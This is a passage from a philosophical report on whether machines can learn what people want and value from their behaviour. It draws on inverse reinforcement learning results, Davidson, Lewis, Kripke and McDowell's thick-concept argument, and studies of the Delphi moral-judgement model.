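We can test the comparison by supplying the missing fact. Once we know the angle of the sun, we can calculate the height, just as we can work out much of what Ana wants once we know how she plans. But even if we knew exactly how she plans and what she wants, it wouldn't follow that she ought to smoke or that the machine ought to help her. Hume's law is about this further step, which the theorem doesn't cover.

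Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which it can't deduce from observation. They chose the name because these assumptions include beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A belief about likelihood, such as the belief that few people live only for stamps, is descriptive in this report's sense.

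The part about rationality is harder to classify. Anyone who calls Ana's trip to the drawer a mistake is judging it by some standard. Often the standard is her own, and then we can replace the judgement with a description of how she regrets such trips the next morning and asks people to prevent them. But people who agree on descriptions like these can still disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles violate standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If they had all the relevant facts, their dispute was probably normative. But like the burglar's "ought" about the ladder, it was about how to pursue an aim, not which aims are good.

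The meaning of "want" may also exclude some accounts. If a desire disposes people to bring about what they desire, as Michael Smith held, then a state that always leads Ana away from something can't be a desire for it. That would rule out the anti-greedy account before we made any observations. (The next section asks whether such rules for interpreting people are value judgements in disguise.)

The sensible accounts that remain can still conflict. A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a man who drinks a lot of coffee. One machine might infer that he would rather not drink it and does so only because he can't wake up otherwise. Another might infer that he wants heroin, because he would act as if he wanted it once he tried it, and that he is making a mistake by not trying it. Both machines predict that he will keep drinking coffee and avoiding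 heroin.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

The theorem treats speech as another action, so asking the man whether he wants heroin doesn't by itself settle the question. Each absurd account of Ana, for example, also predicts that she will say "I want to stop smoking". On the greedy account, she says it because saying it is rewarding. Her words help only if we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want. That is a modest assumption about people in general, and it requires no assumption about cigarettes.

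We could also look at how she reaches her decisions. The theorem is about policies, and two very different processes can produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this in an appendix with a game of poker. Alice has three kings and two tens, a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to match his bet. They will then show their cards, and the winner will take the money.

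She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large sum, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the two tens. These reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet either would lead her to match the bet. We could tell them apart if we could read the procedure in her head. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if it is above a half. If she wants Bob to win, she estimates it from his manner and matches the bet if it is below a half.

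Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for. A label such as "chance of winning" is easy to read in a program they wrote themselves, but neurons have no labels. Experiments can reduce this difficulty, as they did for the maze-solving network. If Ana's planner were indifferent, no state in her brain would steer her as the cheese channels steered the simulated mouse. Finding such a state could therefore rule out the indifferent account, which her behaviour alone can't do.

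People work out what others want without looking inside their heads. Ana's sister is fairly sure that Ana wants to stop and sometimes fails, and most of their friends would agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. These assumptions vary somewhat. In a 1984 study that the paper cites, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The assumptions may also work badly for minds very unlike our own, so relying on them to interpret an alien would be risky.

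Nothing in the theorem prevents a machine that deals with Ana from acquiring the same assumptions as her sister, whether her sister got them from evolution or upbringing. Engineers can build some of them in, as they do when they choose a positive β. A language model can learn others from novels and advice columns, provided that it treats their judgements about what people meant to do as reasonably reliable.

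### If the observer knows how people plan

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate worked out exactly what behaviour leaves open about desire when the observer does know what kind of planner it is dealing with.

If a person follows the last section's formula, with its β, we can still be unsure about their rewards in two ways. First, we may not know which moment a reward belongs to. If Ana always drinks tea after boiling the kettle, we can't tell whether she values the tea or the boiling. Second, we may not know how much she values each outcome when the result depends on chance. Suppose a vending machine gives her tea or coffee with equal probability, and we learn that pressing the button is worth 5 to her on average. Tea could be worth 10 and coffee 0, or the other way round.

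Neither doubt matters while her surroundings stay the same, because all the remaining reward functions rank her possible policies in the same order. We learn less if she never makes mistakes. Somebody who always chooses tea shows that she likes it best, but not whether she prefers coffee to juice. If she occasionally made mistakes, we could tell, because she would choose whichever of those two she likes better more often than the other.

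Even a small change in the surroundings can make our estimate badly wrong. Suppose the vending machine begins to give tea 51% of the time. The old average of 5 also fits a value of 1,000 for tea and −990 for coffee, or the reverse. Pressing the button is now worth about 25 in the first case and about −15 in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart as their measure allows. A typical estimate need not be this bad, because nobody values a cup of tea a hundred times more than everything else in her day, and an observer who assumes this can exclude the most extreme cases. But this is again an assumption about people that doesn't come from the behaviour.

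They also asked what happens if the observer assumes the wrong planner. An observer who uses the formula with the wrong β still gets the whole ranking of policies right, but any other error can make the ranking wrong. The observer can be wrong about much more and still find the best policy, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often. Ana may not meet this condition. If she wants above all to stop but still smokes on most evenings, her most frequent action isn't her best one, and the machine will conclude that she wants to smoke. Even a small error about how much she discounts the future can lead to a very large error about what she wants.

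Discounting is another difficulty. The standard formula uses a constant factor for each step of delay, like the corridor robot's 0.9, but people seem to be closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone considering joining a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, and k is 1. From home, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without the benefits she joined for, even though she followed her preferences at every step.

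Skalse and Abate prove that for people like this, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy, even if the observer has exactly the right model of how they discount the future. It is also unclear what "best" should mean, since her preference at home conflicts with her preference at the gym. The same conflict would arise if Ana asked on Sunday to be refused a cigarette on Thursday.

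### What one choice may express

Spizzirri makes a non-mathematical argument from underdetermination. Companies often train language models on records of which of two answers people preferred. He points out that a person's choice may express a deep ethical commitment, a momentary whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to influence how the machine will behave later, and that the record is the same in every case. He thinks no amount of behavioural data can resolve this ambiguity, because the gap is between what someone chose and what ought to be chosen.

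Suppose Ana compares two replies to a smoker who wants to quit and prefers the stricter one. Spizzirri's five explanations all concern what was going on in her mind, and each leads us to expect different behaviour from her.

| Why Ana chose the stricter reply | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Commitment | She makes the same choice next month, even at some cost to herself |
| Whim | Her choices vary from day to day for no clear reason |
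| Conformity | She chooses differently when nobody will know |
| Misunderstanding | She changes her choice when someone explains the replies |
| Strategy | She chooses differently if she learns that the company won't use her answer |

So more data would help separate the explanations, if we make the usual assumptions about how people's choices reflect their reasons. A company that keeps only one click from each person has too little data to do this.

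Spizzirri anticipates the reply that engineers can assume people have a utility function, a single scale on which they value everything, and estimate it from data. He objects that this assumption is a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. But as a claim about how people's preferences are organised, it is descriptive and may well be false. It becomes normative when somebody decides that a machine should maximise whatever the scale measures.

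The normative questions in Spizzirri's example go beyond his list. Should the company give a commitment more weight than a whim, or ignore a choice that rests on a misunderstanding? The facts about Ana's state of mind don't settle this by themselves, so Spizzirri is right to appeal to Hume here. Even if she is sincerely and lastingly committed to the stricter reply, it could still be the worse advice.

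## Whether ascribing a desire is already a value judgement

This report has so far treated "Ana wants a cigarette" as a plain fact about Ana, like her height. Some philosophers argue instead that we can work out what a person wants only by judging what it would make sense for her to want, so every ascription of a desire includes an evaluation. If they are right, a machine that has only plain facts about Ana can't know what she wants, and the simplest reply to the gap argument fails.

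### Making sense of people

The view owes most to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we explain an action by pairing a belief with a desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes the switch will turn it on. The pair explains his action by showing why it was sensible. If he wanted light but believed the switch rang a bell, we would still not understand why he flipped it.

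However, many pairs of beliefs and desires fit any one action. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry day may want to stay dry and expect rain, or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. The encyclopedia article *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* points out that if we could ascribe such odd beliefs freely, ascribing them would no longer explain anything. Davidson's remedy was to look for an interpretation that makes a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as far as we can judge.

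The principle of charity is to interpret people as having mostly true beliefs. Davidson later admitted that "charity" was a misnomer, because he thought interpreters have no choice but to follow it. A man can be wrong about whether there is a wolf in his garden. But if he also says that wolves have feathers and sing at dawn, "wolf" is probably his word for a blackbird. There are similar limits on which desires we can ascribe to someone. In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he can't say what he wants it for, or what would be nice about having it, we begin to doubt that we have understood him.

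Davidson reached a conclusion similar to that of the gap argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he denied that any strict, non-normative laws connect mental states with physical ones. To describe Ana's wishes, her sister has to ask whether they make sense, which a physicist describing Ana's brain doesn't have to do.

### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing about his mind. Lewis asked how the physical facts determine what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean, rather than how we could find these things out. He proposed six principles that a correct interpretation should more or less satisfy.

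| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for the life he has had |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say his word for "lion" only when there is a lion, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
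| Manifestation | What he could be brought to say normally shows what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

The first two principles rule out the absurd accounts of Ana that fit all her behaviour. The claim that she hates everything she chooses violates Rationalization, and the claim that she lives only for stamps violates Charity. Lewis didn't believe that two very different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show that we had not yet found all the principles. He accepted that sometimes no interpretation fits perfectly and several fit about equally well. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and Ana on her fourth evening may be another.

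These two principles are also the ones stated in evaluative words, "ought" and "good reasons". But Lewis explained what Karl ought to desire as what, in our opinion, we would have desired in his place. He answered the complaint that this is only our opinion by asking whether we should use one we don't hold. He then refined the principle so that Karl need not be just like his interpreters. The refined version requires one set of basic values that would lead to roughly our desires, given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's, given his. The match is only rough because upbringing also affects desires. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

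Under this refined form of the principle, we compare Karl's desires with ours, and whether they are similar is a matter of fact. Lewis also thought that the principles came from a common-sense theory of people. The theory consists of definitions of "belief" and "desire" and the claim that human beings have states that fit them. A desire would then be whatever state plays a certain role, and we could say that Karl had such a state without approving of it.

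Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, corrected one feature of this account. Suppose a particular circuit state stores the number 6099241494 in a certain model of calculator. One calculator of that model has a factory defect that gives this state unusual effects. Nothing about that calculator alone would justify saying that the state stores the number, but it still does, because it does in others of the same model. Similarly, Karl might desire fame even if the best interpretation of him in isolation would not include that desire. So Ana's desires need not all make sense, as long as most people's do.

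### Dennett's stance

Daniel Dennett used "ought" in a similar way but for prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents in its circuits. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers designed it to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.

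The last method is usually the only practical one against a good chess program. A human opponent who uses it asks what the program's latest move would be good *for*. She uses the standards of good chess to find the threat, then tries to counter it.

Lewis thought that desires were inner states with a typical role. Dennett thought that to have desires was to behave in ways the intentional stance reliably predicts, whatever the machinery inside. He was therefore more willing than Lewis to apply the stance to simple machines, even thermostats, and to accept that two interpretations might work equally well with no further fact to decide between them. In both accounts, though, an interpreter can use a standard of rationality as a tool, much as a surveyor uses a perfectly straight line to describe a crooked wall.

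### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave a different reason for thinking that norms are part of the mind. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

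x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, she should have answered 5 to stay faithful to what she meant. All her past answers fit both functions. She may protest that she learned to add by counting two piles of beans together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. This leaves open what makes it true that she meant plus.

One answer is that she was always disposed to say 125. Kripke replied that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, so she has no disposition to add them correctly, yet "plus" applies to them too. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry the one, she will write 68 + 57 = 115. If she meant whatever function she was disposed to calculate, 115 would be the right answer, and she could never get a sum wrong.

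Kripke's last reply was that a disposition concerns what she *will* say, whereas what she means by "plus" determines what she *should* say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) reports that he also called the relation between intention and future action normative rather than descriptive.

Suppose Ana resolves to stop smoking for good but smokes on the fifth evening. If her resolution were just her disposition, she would have resolved to stop for four days and succeeded. We can say she failed at her goal only if what she resolved to do can differ from what she was disposed to do.

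### From "correct" to "ought"

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Boghossian argued that meaning implies norms. If "green" means green, it is correct to apply the word only to green things, and he thought that truths about how one ought to use the word follow immediately.

He later extended the claim to thoughts. He argued that because a belief is correct only if it is true, one ought to believe something only if it is true. He also held that nobody can understand what it is for a thought to have content without understanding the role of content in belief, and that the concept of desire depends on the concept of belief. On this view, "Ana wants a cigarette" has normative implications too, because it ascribes a state with content.

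Ralph Wedgwood instead proposed that only a person's *rational* dispositions determine the content of her thoughts, and that rationality is normative. This handles the forgotten carry, because the habit of carrying is rational and the slip is not.

Allan Gibbard's position is more moderate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, he thinks the concept of meaning is normative but the property it refers to is not. Similarly, a cook's concept of water differs from a chemist's concept of H₂O, though both refer to the same substance. If desire is like this, Ana's sister and a machine might refer to the same craving, she with a normative concept and the machine with a descriptive one.

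Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Against Content Normativity*, reject Boghossian's first step. They agree that thoughts have conditions under which they are correct, but consider this "normatively innocent". The word "correct" may only separate true statements from false ones. If Ana's sister tells her that the packet is empty when it isn't, she has said something false, but that doesn't settle whether she ought to have said it, because she may have had a good reason.

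Defenders such as Daniel Whiting reply that the sister did have a duty to use the word correctly, but that her concern for Ana outweighed it. But Anandi Hattiangadi points out that no such duty seems to remain when neither speaker nor listener cares about the truth, as when people swap tall stories. Nor can anyone have a duty to apply "green" to every green thing, since there are too many. Whiting therefore suggests that speakers are only permitted, not required, to apply a word where it is correct.

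The norm for belief also has problems. To follow the rule "believe that it is raining only if it is raining", Ana must first decide whether it is raining, and by then she has the belief. Whatever she has decided will also comply with the rule as she applies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire the concept of desire before that of belief, which challenges the claim that the concept of desire depends on that of belief.

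Other philosophers think that norms create content. Glüer and Wikforss object that following a rule requires either an intention to follow it or only regular behaviour. If it requires an intention, that intention has content, which requires another rule, and so on without end. If it requires only regular behaviour, "rule" is just another word for a regularity. In other work, they make a similar point about Davidson. If the principle of charity settles what a belief or a desire *is*, it isn't a rule about what anyone ought to do, just as having three sides makes a figure a triangle without implying that figures ought to have three sides.

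The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that Kripke's point about mistakes required only a theory that leaves room for error, not norms. Suppose someone sees a cow on a dark night and says "horse". Fodor argued that cows can cause her to say "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would cause her to say it even if cows never did. The word therefore means horse, and applying it to the cow is a mistake. Accounts based on biological function instead explain mistakes by the function a state acquired through its history.

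Kripke's sceptic can still ask why Fodor's principle, rather than a rival that fits quus, fixes what a word means. Glüer and Wikforss themselves say that their arguments don't support naturalism. But the fact that we haven't worked out what fixes meaning is no evidence that a value does. The step to "ought" looks even weaker for desires than for meaning, as Hume's burglar shows.

### Do facts depend on norms?

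In a post called *Is requires ought*, Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has worked on AI alignment, argues that factual claims already rely on norms. For example, she believes there is a plate on her desk because she sees it, and because she takes her eyes to be there to inform her about such things and to be working well. Saying what eyes are *for* is already close to saying what they ought to do. She depends on her own reasoning in the same way. She can't justifiably believe that she has checked a proof unless she was trying to read the symbols properly.

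Part of this is a point about probability. Suppose Taylor thinks at first that a plate is as likely to be there as not, and also that her eyes would report a plate in either case. After the report, the probability of a plate is

(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 1 × ½) = ½

which is what it was before. She can't consistently become certain on the strength of a report that she thinks would have come anyway. So anyone who relies on a source, and thinks about it, has to regard the source as reliable.

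One reader objected that a computer program can prove theorems of arithmetic without accepting any "ought". Taylor answered that such a program can't ask where its axioms came from, so her argument doesn't apply to it. Anyone who says the program has beliefs is already interpreting it as something that has a function and could be broken. A mathematician who trusts its results must also follow norms when checking that it works.

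Another reader noted that cats find their way around furniture without wondering what their eyes are for. We could credit them with unspoken norms, the reader said, but we could do the same for a rock. Taylor replied that if we describe a cat as having beliefs at all, the best description includes trust in what it sees, and that otherwise there is nothing to say about its "is" or its "ought". She added that she had limited her claim to reasoners who reflect on and justify their beliefs. The reader thought this a severe limit, since even people seldom do that.

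The step from reliability to norms is also doubtful. "My eyes are reliable" is a descriptive claim, and a reasoner can accept it without accepting any "ought". Taylor's "ought" comes from the idea of *trying* to reason well. She explained that by "should" she meant roughly that the agent has a set point, a condition it works to bring about, which makes her "should" purposive rather than normative. She didn't claim that every "ought" a reasoner must accept is true, or that we can derive all of them from facts.

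Her argument therefore does not challenge Hume's law. If the argument succeeds, it shows that a reasoner who checks her own beliefs has at least one aim, which is to check them properly. A machine that checked its own beliefs would have that aim too, so it would be more than a store of descriptions.

### Using a standard and accepting it

Suppose Davidson is right that ascribing desires requires standards of rationality. A machine that works out Ana's goal from her steps already applies such a standard, because it assumes she usually walks towards what she wants. Davidson's point supports the gap argument only if the machine must also *accept* the standard as a guide to what anyone ought to do.

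It seems that an interpreter can often ascribe a desire without making a value judgement. Searle's anthropologist could work out what Jones ought to do by local custom without endorsing the custom. A follower of Davidson could answer that the anthropologist also assumes that Jones acts sensibly in light of his beliefs, and that she can't treat this as one more local custom, since without it she couldn't ascribe beliefs to him at all. That may be so, but a tobacco company's machine could rely on the same assumption every time it interpreted Ana and use what it learned to sell her more cigarettes. It would only need to accept that people mostly act sensibly in light of their beliefs.

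It matters more whose standards a machine uses. Suppose Ana leaves her cigarettes on the balcony and it rains on them all night. Her sister, who can't imagine wanting to smoke, concludes that Ana meant to ruin them. A friend who smokes concludes that she forgot them. Each interprets Ana by her own standards. A machine gets its standards from the people who built it and wrote its training text, and if they regarded every cigarette as a lapse, it may never recognise when Ana has calmly decided to have one. Further evidence can often correct such errors, for instance if she swears when she finds the packet soaked. Where no evidence could decide, Davidson would say there is no single right answer for the machine to miss. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the lesson of indeterminacy is that no one way of settling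 what people mean and believe is uniquely correct.

If interpreters really must accept norms and not just use them, a machine with nothing but descriptions couldn't know what Ana wants. But it couldn't know what she believes either, because the arguments of Davidson, Kripke and Boghossian apply to beliefs as much as to desires. On their view, "Ana believes that the packet is in the drawer" requires norms just as "Ana wants the packet" does. The line in the gap argument would then no longer fall between facts and goals.

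The problem also affects premise 1, that machines have descriptive representations. If a thing can represent something only when norms apply to it, then norms already apply to any machine that represents the packet as being in the drawer. What the machine represents is still just a packet in a drawer, with no "ought" in it. So premise 1 holds as a claim about the content of the machine's representations, but not as a claim that the machine has nothing to do with norms. The defender needs that stronger claim to keep the machine on the "is" side of the gap.

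A defender could fall back on the claim that machines don't represent anything and that people read meanings into their states. On that view, the machine in the hallway knows neither where the cigarettes are nor that Ana wants them. This is a doubt about whether machines have minds at all, and it doesn't depend on the difference between "is" and "ought".

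## Whether an outsider can learn words like cruel and kind

Even if a machine can know what people want, it may not understand the words they use to describe it. Ana is in her third week without cigarettes and has been snapping at her sister. She tells a machine that she wants to be kinder. The machine can record this as a fact about her, but to help, it has to work out which actions would be kind. That can change from day to day, since phoning her sister might be kind tonight but a nuisance tomorrow.

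"Kind" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) also lists courageous, tactful, selfish, boorish and cruel. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate but describe very little. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) illustrates the difference with reviews of a film of *Brideshead Revisited*. Calling the film bad tells us only to expect little of it, while the critic who called it dull and perfunctory also told us something about what it was like.

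If "kind" meant a plain description plus approval, a machine could learn the description and ignore the approval. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that some evaluative words may have no such description. If he was right, a being that didn't see the point of kindness couldn't tell what Ana was asking for, which would give the gap argument some support.

### McDowell's outsider

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, McDowell imagines an outsider observing a close-knit community that has its own idea of some virtue. McDowell thinks the outsider doesn't need to share the community's admiration for it. But he doubts that an outsider who makes no attempt to understand why its members admire it could learn to predict which new actions they would count as examples of the virtue.

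Tact shows why this is plausible. Roberts points out that slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting people is impolite, but it can be tactful if it saves them from a blunder. An outsider who recorded only who spoke, when and how loudly might be unable to tell tactful behavior from tactless behavior. Someone who knows that tact involves sparing people's feelings can see what the tactful actions have in common.

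Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if nothing unites all the things it applies to except something evaluative. Cruelty may be shapeless even though whether an act is cruel depends on the plain facts, so that two acts alike in every other respect must either both be cruel or both not be. McDowell argued that this dependence requires only some plain difference wherever our judgements differ. As Roberts quotes him, there may still be "no way, expressible at the level supervened upon, of grouping just such items together", where the level supervened upon is that of the plain facts.

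Suppose we toss a coin for each whole number from 1 to 100 and paint the number red for heads and blue for tails. Each number then has a fixed colour, so any two that differ in colour must be different numbers. But the red numbers probably have nothing in common except that they are red.

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs about moral facts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

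1. People apply some moral words by genuine standards, and aren't just venting their feelings.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, applying a word by genuine standards means responding to a natural kind of thing, which one could in principle describe without moral words.
3. An outsider could in principle learn which things belong to any such kind.
4. But the outsider could not learn to apply at least one of these moral words, even in principle.
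5. So non-cognitivism is false.

The gap argument depends on the fourth premise and on the claim that a machine is in the same position as the outsider, but not on the conclusion about non-cognitivism. McDowell's example makes the fourth premise plausible but doesn't prove it. Blomberg says it rests on a contestable intuition about what the outsider could do, and Roberts notes that McDowell never claimed to have a proof.

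### Separating description from attitude

The English philosopher R. M. Hare, one of McDowell's targets, thought that a word like "kind" has a descriptive meaning, which determines what the word applies to, and an evaluative meaning, which expresses approval. He saw no difficulty for the outsider. Suppose a hard-bitten man doesn't value kindness but can recognise the qualities that other people call kind, and he meets someone with slightly different qualities. Hare thought the man could predict that people would call this person kind too, since he only has to be confident that *they* will approve.

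Blomberg objects that Hare assumes what he needs to show. The hard-bitten man can apply the word "kind" to new cases if the qualities people call kind share a plain description, but McDowell doubted that there is always such a description. Hare also seems to think his opponents require the man to value kindness himself, which McDowell had explicitly denied.

Simon Blackburn, another English philosopher, argues that description and attitude can be separated even if an outsider can't predict how a word will be used. One of his examples is the word "fat" said with a sneer. People who sneer at fat people may make an exception for the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him so much in other ways. An outsider who knew only that the word applies to fat people would wrongly expect them to sneer at Pavarotti. The attitude therefore affects which people the word applies to, but we can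 still easily tell the description from the attitude.

Blackburn rejects the second premise instead. He thinks nobody supposes that all funny things share some plain feature, yet we manage to talk about them. To be consistent, we should worry if we react differently to two cases and can't find any difference between them. But he thinks "cruel" and "courageous" have a rough descriptive shape. We know that people who call someone courageous usually approve of her for overcoming dangers that would daunt others. He also expects most such words to have a shape, because words without one would be harder to teach.

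This matters for machines because whether we can split a word's meaning is a separate question from whether an outsider can learn to use the word. Roberts describes ways of splitting "tactful" that leave an outsider no better able to use it. In one, a tactful act is good because of certain plain features, but whether those features make it good depends on context in a way no finite set of rules can capture.

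### Learning from finitely many cases

One argument against McDowell uses the red and blue numbers. A child who memorised the colours of the first hundred numbers could not tell what colour 101 would be. But children who have heard people call a few dozen things cruel can usually apply the word to something new. So the cruel things must have something in common that the children have picked up.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made an argument of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). (Smith's account of desire appeared earlier.) They begin with how plain facts guide moral judgement. We hear that someone broke a promise and conclude that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to our first opinion. They argue that people couldn't learn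 to respond to facts this way from a finite number of lessons unless there was a pattern to learn.

Wittgenstein said that games have no one thing in common, only overlapping similarities. Chess and football both have a winner, for example, while football and throwing a ball against a wall both involve a ball. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answered that the pattern might be that every game has at least one feature from some list. This could make it too easy to find a pattern, because the members of *any* collection share the feature of belonging to it. So the list must also work for games we haven't seen yet.

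Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, collects several replies. In one, the philosopher Jay Garfield argues that if the pattern were simple enough for people to learn, it would be odd that nobody has written it down. This argument isn't very strong, since people also learn to speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

Tsu's next two replies draw on research into how people use concepts. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one. She concluded that we learn most concepts from typical examples, not by finding something that all the examples share. The philosopher John Horty thinks we learn rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly", and also learn when to set them aside.

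Both accounts may be right about people, but they don't support the gap argument, because each describes a pattern that a machine could learn. One pattern is a typical example with a measure of how similar other things are to it, and the other is a rule with a set of exceptions. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who agrees with McDowell about shapelessness, suggested in the 1990s that artificial neural networks show how someone could learn a shapeless concept. Blomberg cites him as evidence that shapelessness might be compatible with a scientific account of how people learn.

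The last reply is closer to McDowell's own view. Whether two things are similar depends on who is comparing them and why. Jadeite and nephrite are minerals with different chemical compositions, but people call both of them jade. Tsu also describes an elderly man who dances in a colourful costume for his aged parents. People in China would regard this as filial piety, the respect that children owe their parents. A foreigner could watch many such dances and notice everything they have in common, but still not see what they had to do with piety.

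On this view, perhaps only people who share the concern behind the word can see the pattern. Roberts distinguishes two versions. In the weaker one, all tactful acts share some set of plain features, but an outsider is very unlikely to find them without engaging with what people value about tact. In the stronger one, which is McDowell's, tactful acts need not share any such features for an outsider to find, because what unites them is evaluative.

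Even in the stronger version, someone could explain to the foreigner that the man is willing to look silly to make his parents happy. The foreigner might then recognise filial piety in a son who pretends to lose at cards, even if he thinks grown men should have more dignity. The English philosopher Bernard Williams, who accepted much of McDowell's argument, thought an observer could learn to anticipate how people use such a word without sharing their values, provided he imaginatively grasped its evaluative point.

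Blomberg complains that it isn't clear what this involves if the observer neither accepts the values nor just learns an equivalent plain description. But historians seem to do it regularly. An atheist who has spent years reading medieval sermons can often tell what a monk would have considered blasphemous, including things that no sermon mentions. She does it by asking what would have seemed insulting to God.

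### Delphi

Learning from sermons is fairly close to what a language model does. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues released Delphi (journal version 2025), a program that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child wrong. These verdicts change with the facts, much as ours do in the example of the broken promise.

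Delphi learned from a large collection of situations paired with people's judgements. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) examined this collection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* and criticised the whole project. The descriptions of situations came partly or entirely from Reddit, and much of the material was from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, supplied the judgements. These workers were overwhelmingly white and American, where the original datasets gave information about them. A program trained on their judgements could easily miss the point of the old man's dance.

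Delphi also mixed up different kinds of judgement. It answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both if you are Mormon and if you are pregnant. The first answer is about health, and the coffee answers are presumably about religion and health, respectively. These answers aren't exactly mistakes, since we use "bad" and "shouldn't" in all these ways, but they are what one would expect from an outsider who had learned when people say "bad" without learning what moral criticism is for.

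Another criticism is that a sentence leaves out most of a situation. Talat and colleagues cite research in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when acting them out in virtual reality than when reading about them. Sentences can also be ambiguous. Delphi rated "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than stabbing someone over a cheeseburger, but the first phrase could mean that the cheeseburger was the weapon or that the victim was holding it.

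Talat and colleagues conclude that a system like Delphi can at best approximate what the people it learned from judged at the time. They consider this a serious failing in a program that gives moral verdicts, because they think ethics develops through debate and can't be an average of opinions. (The next section discusses whether people's judgements are a good guide to what is right.) But McDowell thought his outsider could not predict a community's judgements in new cases. So even if nobody should take its advice, a machine that predicted them well would know something that, according to the gap argument, it can't know.

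### Features and verdicts

One way to build an outsider deliberately is to ask people only about plain features and have a machine work out the verdict. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared this method with asking people for the verdict directly. They invented four codes of rules, covering clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The dog code prohibited dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*.

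The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into two groups. The first group didn't see the rule and only said whether each feature was present. If someone said a dog was large, the researchers counted this as a judgement that the dog broke the rule. The second group read the rule, said whether the dog broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people in each group judged each one.

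Since a dog breaks the rule if and only if it has at least one of the three features, the two methods should give the same result, but the first usually produced more violations. In an invented example, 12 of the 20 people in the first group say that a certain dog has at least one of the features, which counts as 60% for a violation, but only 8 people in the second group, or 40%, say that the same dog breaks the rule. The actual difference between the groups averaged about 20 percentage points for dogs and meals and about 10 for clothes and comments.

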